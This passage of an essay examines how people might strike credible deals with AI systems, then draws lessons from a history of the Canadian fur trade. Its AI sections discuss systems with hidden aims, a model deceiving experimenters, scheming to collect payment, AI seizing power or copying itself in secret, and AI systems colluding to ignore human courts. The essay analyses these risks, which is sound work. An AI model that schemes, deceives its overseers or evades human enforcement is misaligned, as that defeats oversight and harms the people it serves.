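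The less an AI system trusts people to keep a promise, the more they must offer it. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything it wants without a deal, and values each part of that equally. If it thinks people are 25 per cent likely to keep their promise, they must offer at least 4 per cent of what it wants. If it thinks they are 5 per cent likely to keep it, they must offer at least 20 per cent. Redwood Research points out that an implausibly generous offer can arouse suspicion.

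How much an AI system can demand in a deal also depends on whether people could make the deal with another system instead. If three systems know about the same security flaw and the developer needs to hear about it from only one, each has a reason to accept less than the others. Competition helps people here, unless the systems are copies that all hold out for the same terms.

### Why an AI system might doubt the offer

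Developers choose what an AI system learns and often test it with invented situations, so an offer to pay it for admitting hidden aims could be another test. The system may also forget the negotiation while the developer remembers it. If the system does admit to hidden aims, the developer can retrain it without paying, and the system can't sue to enforce the offer.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests three remedies. Developers could refuse to make fake offers, choose a phrase that they would use only when telling the truth, and compensate AI systems harmed by helping people. Developers could still use invented situations in tests that leave out the phrase.

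Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated staff could put statements between special "honesty tags", and filters would remove the tags from everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would review every use of the tags each quarter. The company would also keep the weights of every model it had deployed, so that it could compensate them later. But a wary AI system would have good reason to ask questions, because the draft doesn't settle how firmly each rule would bind the company or how the company could change it, and it describes compensation only as an intention.

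In Redwood Research's proposal, the foundation's trustees could make contracts on the AI system's behalf. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes an alternative in which a developer signs contracts with several people whom the system trusts. These people publicly recommend that AI systems work for the developer. If the AI systems behave as agreed, the developer pays the people who signed the contracts, and they can sue if it doesn't.

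Each of these people also promises to spend the money as the AI system asks. No court would enforce that promise, so the system would want to spread the risk over several people, preferably in different countries. One commenter suggested that an escrow agent hold the money so that nobody would be tempted to keep it. Another objected that the system would struggle to tell whether the contracts were real.

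### Short deals that both sides can check

Credibility may be easier to achieve than these proposals suggest. A developer can compensate an AI system immediately and irreversibly, for example by running a computation the system has asked for. A system that does AI research for its developer may also be able to judge whether an offer is real. It needs accurate beliefs about AI to do that research well, and those beliefs would also help it work out how hard it would be to fake the evidence for the offer.

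But even if the AI system believes an offer, the offer can fail because there is too little to gain. A single company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. If AI improves quickly, there may be little time between when people don't yet need to pay AI systems and when the systems are so strong that they would refuse any offer people could afford.

People also have to be able to trust the AI system. They can test a security flaw as soon as the system reports it, but they might need years to judge whether it did its best on safety research. If it promises not to seize power, they may not discover that it was lying until it is too late. The most promising early deals therefore exchange immediate payment for information that people can check.

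Researchers have already tried a small deal with an AI model. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000.

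Offering the model money made no more difference than offering it a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So the experiment sets a small precedent for keeping promises to AI systems, but it is weak evidence that payment would influence a system that wanted resources. Payment could also create bad incentives. Transformer suggests that if a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI system might scheme more and save the evidence to collect the money.

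### Who would enforce a judgment

Salib and Goldstein assume that judges, police and even soldiers would enforce the law. That may be enough against an AI system of roughly human ability, since a court could freeze its bank account or order data centres to stop running it. But people might need AI to work out whether such a system had broken a complicated contract or where it had hidden its money. If there were only one AI system, the court would have to ask the defendant or one of its copies. If there were several, the court could hire a rival and pay it from the money recovered, as long as the rival made its own decisions.

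A single AI system might also become too powerful for any court to restrain. Its relationship with humanity would then resemble that between the great powers in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In one example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each tenfold increase in resources matters equally to them, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, so both would much prefer a deal that gave them 5,000 each. But if one later became confident of winning everything, it would have a strong reason to break the deal.

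Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see how strong the other is, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The first two conditions would be hard to meet with an AI system that could copy itself quickly and in secret.

Several AI systems might support a court that none of them controls, depending on whom they expect to face in it. Suppose a system expects to win 30 a year in cases against other AI systems and to lose 20 in cases brought by people. It gains 10 a year from courts that work, so it has a reason to support them even when it loses a case. If it expects to win only 5 from other AI systems, it is better off with weak courts. If all the systems are in that position, they share an interest in ignoring judgments that favour people.

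AI systems would gain most if they could settle their own disputes privately and ignore human courts. While the systems still needed those courts, people could try to prevent this by refusing to enforce an AI system's contracts with other AI systems if it had not paid what it owed to people.

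## A historical test: the Canadian fur trade before and after 1821

The Canadian fur trade offers a long record of people bargaining with powerful companies they could rarely take to court. In the eighteenth century, Indigenous trappers near some trading posts could choose between rival buyers, while trappers near other posts had only one. In 1821 the two largest buyers merged, leaving most trappers with only one buyer.

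### How the trade worked

European hatters made felt from the soft inner hair of beaver pelts. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, the Hudson's Bay Company, given an English royal charter in 1670, built posts on the shore of the bay and waited for Indigenous traders to bring furs. French traders instead travelled inland to the trappers. Many of the Indigenous traders who came to the bay were middlemen. *The Indian and the Fur Trade* (Peterson and Afinson, 1985) reviews research on Cree middlemen who bargained hard with the company and then sold used goods at high mark-ups to peoples further inland.

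Trappers and traders bartered, counting in "made beaver", a unit equal to the value of one prime beaver pelt. Innis's *Fur Trade in Canada*, first published in 1930, quotes an example that a company director gave in 1821. A trapper brings in pelts worth 47 made beaver, and the trader gives him 47 quills as tokens. The trapper spends 11 on a gun, 9 on cloth, 8 on a blanket and the rest on powder, shot, a kettle and tools.

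The company had official price lists. At York Factory, its largest post, a gallon of brandy cost 4 made beaver and a blanket cost 7. But the company encouraged its traders to get better terms when they could. If a trader charged five pelts for a gallon of brandy, the fifth was part of what the company called the overplus. Peterson and Afinson explain that scholars who saw only the official lists had concluded that trappers weren't interested in profit. Arthur Ray and Donald Freeman then used the posts' accounts to show that actual prices varied widely and that trappers bargained over them.

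Traders also gave presents, such as beads, knives and fish hooks, and sold goods on credit. A trapper might take ammunition in advance and repay it in furs in October and March. eCampusOntario's *Economics of Fur Trade* points out that credit tied trappers to one post, whereas cash would have let them compare prices elsewhere. The company didn't pay Indigenous people in cash until the late nineteenth century.

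Trappers still depended less on the company than it did on them. Carlos and Lewis estimate that in the eighteenth century, Indigenous people in the region did at least 75 to 80 per cent of their work outside the trade, mostly getting and preparing food. They bought no food from the posts, and even supplied them with fish and fowl.

### What a second buyer was worth

Carlos and Lewis calculated an index of the European goods trappers received for their furs. At Fort Albany it stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It rose to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and kept rising. At York Factory the index had settled at about 70 by 1724. It jumped in 1738, the year La Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied York.

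Furs were also becoming more valuable in Europe, so the company might have paid more anyway. Beaver prices in London rose by 14 per cent between 1731 and 1732, almost as much as the Fort Albany index. But the company had not passed an earlier rise on to the trappers. London prices averaged 7.4 shillings a pelt from 1723 to 1731, about 40 per cent more than in the previous ten years, while the index at Fort Albany hardly moved.

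A third post, Fort Churchill, provides a better test because the company had no French competition there. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, found that rising European prices had little effect on what the company paid trappers at Churchill. The company sold all three posts' furs in Europe, so European demand alone can't explain why it raised prices at only two of them. Competition is the most likely reason, although the French may have chosen the areas with the best furs.

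When trappers earned more for each pelt, they brought in more furs and bought more luxuries, although some Europeans had thought they would work less. At York Factory, alcohol, tobacco and other luxuries rose from 47 per cent of their spending in 1740 to about 60 per cent in 1770. According to eCampusOntario, Carlos and Lewis later estimated that families who traded there consumed goods similar in value to those consumed by English working-class families.

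### The cost in beaver

Fort Albany took in an average of nearly 23,000 beaver pelts a year in 1748 and 1749, but fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and only 3,600 in 1770. At York Factory the average fell from 34,300 a year in the early 1740s to 15,500 in the 1760s. These figures leave out pelts that trappers sold to the company's rivals, so they may exaggerate the fall in the total catch.

Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, therefore simulated the beaver population around each post. In their model, a population of *X* grows each year by

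*aX* − *bX*²,

minus the number that hunters take. Growth is fastest when the population is half of what the land can support. Suppose a region can support 100,000 beaver and *a* is 0.3. A population of 50,000 then grows by 7,500 a year, and hunters can take that many for ever. If a higher price leads them to take 10,000 a year, the population falls slowly at first and then quickly, and the last beaver is gone in the thirteenth year. Even if each pelt earned 16 per cent more, the hunters would have earned less in total after 20 years than if they had taken 7,500 a year at the old price.

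The simulations suggest that hunters overhunted beaver around Albany and York but not around Churchill. From the 1730s, beaver stocks fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable catch.

Trappers could have responded to higher prices by catching fewer beaver, but no individual had much reason to. Custom barred outsiders from taking furs for trade in another group's territory but let them kill beaver there for food. This protected people from starvation, but it meant that a hunter who spared a beaver might lose it to someone else. Customs varied across the continent. Ball's *The Monopoly System of Wildlife Management* describes a land tenure system in British Columbia that let Indigenous peoples manage their animals effectively.

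At Churchill the company could expect to buy the next year's beaver too, so it had a reason not to encourage overhunting. The low prices it paid protected the beaver there at the trappers' expense.

### Why the rivals took so long to merge

After Britain conquered New France, Scottish and English merchants in Montreal took over the French trade. Some of them formed the North West Company, which became the Hudson's Bay Company's main rival. By 1816, according to Statistics Canada, the two companies had absorbed or ruined eleven other partnerships and were close to ruin themselves.

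The Hudson's Bay Company and the North West Company competed by paying high prices, but also by handing out liquor, intimidating trappers and seizing each other's furs, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *SIMPSON, Sir GEORGE*. Competition had not always involved so much alcohol. In 1740, when the French were already competing near York Factory, the trappers who traded there bought enough brandy for at most ten small drinks per adult a year. The later rivalry was also much more violent. At Seven Oaks in 1816, allies of the North West Company killed the governor of the Hudson's Bay Company's colony at Red River, near present-day Winnipeg.

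The companies' own workers earned more when companies competed. In 1805, soon after the North West Company had absorbed a smaller rival, ordinary canoemen in the Athabasca district earned 300 to 550 livres a year. In 1819, when the Hudson's Bay Company was competing for furs there, they earned 1,000.

Both companies stood to gain from a merger, which would let them close duplicate posts and stop bidding against each other. In 1804 Edward Ellice, who later became the North West Company's agent in London, offered £103,000 in government stock for the Hudson's Bay Company's rights. The next year the North West Company was willing to pay about £2,000 a year to ship goods through Hudson Bay. In 1810 and 1815 the two sides considered dividing the territory. None of these proposals led to an agreement.

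Carlos and Hoffman (1986), in *The North American Fur Trade*, used the companies' letters to explain the delay. Neither side had full information about the other, and talks broke down because both were committed to a bargaining strategy. When Ellice offered to buy the Hudson's Bay Company shortly before the merger, its directors took the offer as a sign of weakness. The companies' legal rights were also unclear, and conditions in the fur country kept changing. By the time the companies merged, overhunting had destroyed much of what they could have gained.

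Nye (1988), in *Game Theory and the North American Fur Trade*, objected that each failed negotiation should have shown the companies that their demands were unreasonable, just as a long strike can persuade workers that their employer can't afford higher wages. On this view, a lack of information might explain a short conflict but not one that lasted 17 years. Carlos and Hoffman (1988) replied by citing the economist Garth Saloner's model of mergers, in which a firm may compete fiercely to make a rival accept a low takeover price. If the fur companies did this, each would have learned little from the fighting, because a weak company had reason to look strong.

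Outside pressure helped end the conflict. BCcampus' *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* reports that the British government insisted on a merger, and some of the North West Company's partners in the interior wanted one too. The companies merged in March 1821 under the Hudson's Bay Company's name. The agreement set aside 40 of the 100 profit shares for the officers who ran the trade in the interior, but nothing for the trappers. In December the government gave the new company exclusive trading rights for 21 years in lands its charter did not cover.

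### Trappers with one buyer

The rivals had employed about three times as many people as one company needed, according to a history that Innis quotes. The new company closed posts and dismissed staff. George Simpson, who ran its North American trade until his death in 1860, made most of his cost savings at the expense of the lowest-paid workers. On the boats serving the Mackenzie River, steersmen's pay fell from £22 in 1825 to £16 in 1833, and ordinary boatmen's from £17 to £12.

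Trappers faced harder terms too. In an unsigned letter of 1822, which Innis seems to attribute to Simpson, a company official wrote that they "must be ruled with a rod of Iron". He wanted to refuse credit to people in the northern woods, even for ammunition, until they worked harder. But he advised gentler treatment on the plains, where people could live without the company, because he thought that if it withheld goods for a year, they would go back to hunting with bows and spears and lose their taste for tobacco and alcohol. The company therefore had less power over people who could manage without it, even where it had no rival.

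From 1826 some posts gave trappers a fixed amount of credit. The company continued to give presents, which Simpson estimated made up 20 per cent of the goods it sent out. *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)* notes that some historians think trappers paid too much for goods in these years. It also notes that violence and the use of alcohol in trade declined.

It is hard to say how far the merger itself lowered fur prices, because Innis gives only scattered price lists for the years after it, not a continuous index like the one Carlos and Lewis made for the eighteenth century. Comparisons between districts are more useful. When muskrat prices fell in England in 1839, the company began asking for 12 large skins per made beaver across its Northern Department. At Red River, where it had competitors, it asked for only 10, which gave trappers there 20 per cent more for each skin.

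Innis also compares the company's prices with those of the American Fur Company, using evidence given to a British parliamentary committee in 1857. The table converts shillings to dollars at $4.85 to the pound.

| Pelt | Hudson's Bay Company | American Fur Company | American price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 6s ($1.46) | $3.25 | 2.2 |
| Otter | 6s ($1.46) | $3.50 | 2.4 |
| Fisher (a large relative of the marten) | 2s ($0.49) | $2.00 | 4.1 |
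| Silver fox | 10s ($2.43) | $15.00 | 6.2 |

Higher transport costs could explain part of the gap, but the company also made large profits. James Anderson, one of its senior officers, calculated that in the early 1850s furs worth one made beaver cost the company about 7s 11d, including expenses, and brought in 14s 11d. Between 1835 and 1840, the company's annual return on capital ranged from 10 to 25 per cent.

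With no rival in most of its territory, the company tried to restore beaver numbers. In 1830 it limited the year's beaver catch in the Northern Department to 12,670. In 1841 it told 32 posts to buy no more than half as many beaver as they had in 1839. If trappers at these posts killed no beaver, the company gave them ten skins' worth of goods for every nine skins' worth of small furs they sold. These measures only partly worked, because trappers made clothing from the beaver skins they couldn't sell. Feit (2007) argues that the company's leaders at first misunderstood beaver conservation, and that Indigenous hunters helped them begin to understand it.

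Where rivals threatened, the company did the opposite. According to the University of Washington, Simpson had trappers catch as many beaver as possible in the Snake River Basin to create a "fur desert" that would keep Americans away from richer areas further north. The company sent its own trapping expeditions there, so, unlike elsewhere, it did not depend on local people for furs.

### When competition returned

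From 1833 the company also paid a competitor, the American Fur Company, £300 a year to withdraw from three districts near the border. In 1840 the two companies agreed to oppose any third buyer there.

These deals couldn't stop the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European ancestry, from trading across the border. In 1849 the company prosecuted a Métis trader, Guillaume Sayer, for selling furs to Americans. A jury convicted him, but an armed crowd had gathered outside the court and the judge let him go unpunished. The company had lost its monopoly in practice, although its charter had not changed.

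Independent traders then moved north. By 1859 they had reached Norway House, an important post on Lake Winnipeg, and that year the company doubled the price it paid there for marten. The company's beaver exports also rose until 1869, and Innis attributes the rise partly to competition from the south. As in the 1730s, trappers got better prices, but beaver were trapped more heavily.

Historians disagree about how much independence Indigenous people lost through the trade. In Peterson and Afinson's survey, Harold Hickerson compares trappers to colonised workers who lost control of their livelihoods. Toby Morantz finds that Cree people inland from James Bay remained subsistence hunters throughout the eighteenth century. Both may be right about different places and times. Much of the evidence comes from company records, which show trappers' purchases more clearly than their opinions of the terms.

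### What carries over to AI systems

Above all, the fur companies needed the trappers. Even when the Hudson's Bay Company had no rival, it had to keep most of them equipped and willing to trap. It also vaccinated Indigenous communities, and losing its suppliers would have hurt its business. An AI system that could do people's work itself would have no such reason to look after them. It would be more like the company in the Snake River Basin, which used its own trappers there and left few furs for anyone else.

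Most people today also couldn't return to hunting if an AI system offered bad terms. The threat to withhold ammunition would have worked poorly on the plains, but a threat to withhold food, electricity or medicine would be much harder to resist.

The effect of a second buyer on prices is more likely to carry over to AI, as long as AI systems still need something from people. Trappers around Fort Albany gained from a single French rival, and people might similarly get better terms if two AI systems competed for their work. But rivals could also compete in harmful ways. The fur companies gave trappers alcohol and intimidated those who might sell to the other side. AI systems might offer people addictive products or threaten to cut off those who dealt with a competitor.

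Competition between AI systems might also end much sooner. The fur companies spent 17 years failing to agree, partly because neither knew enough about the other. AI systems that could inspect each other's plans and finances might settle on a merger within days, before people had gained much from the rivalry. A government that feared a conflict between AI systems might even prefer a single system and encourage the merger, much as Britain pressed for the merger of 1821 and then protected the new monopoly by law.

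Rival AI systems could use up a town's water much as the fur trade used up the beaver, but limits on use can prevent this. In the 1930s, Cree leaders, the Hudson's Bay Company and the governments of Quebec and Canada set up reserves where only Cree people could trap, within fixed quotas. According to eCampusOntario, the beaver population there doubled every year at first. A town that owned its water could limit how much it sold and let AI systems bid for that amount, so that competition raised the price without emptying the reservoir.
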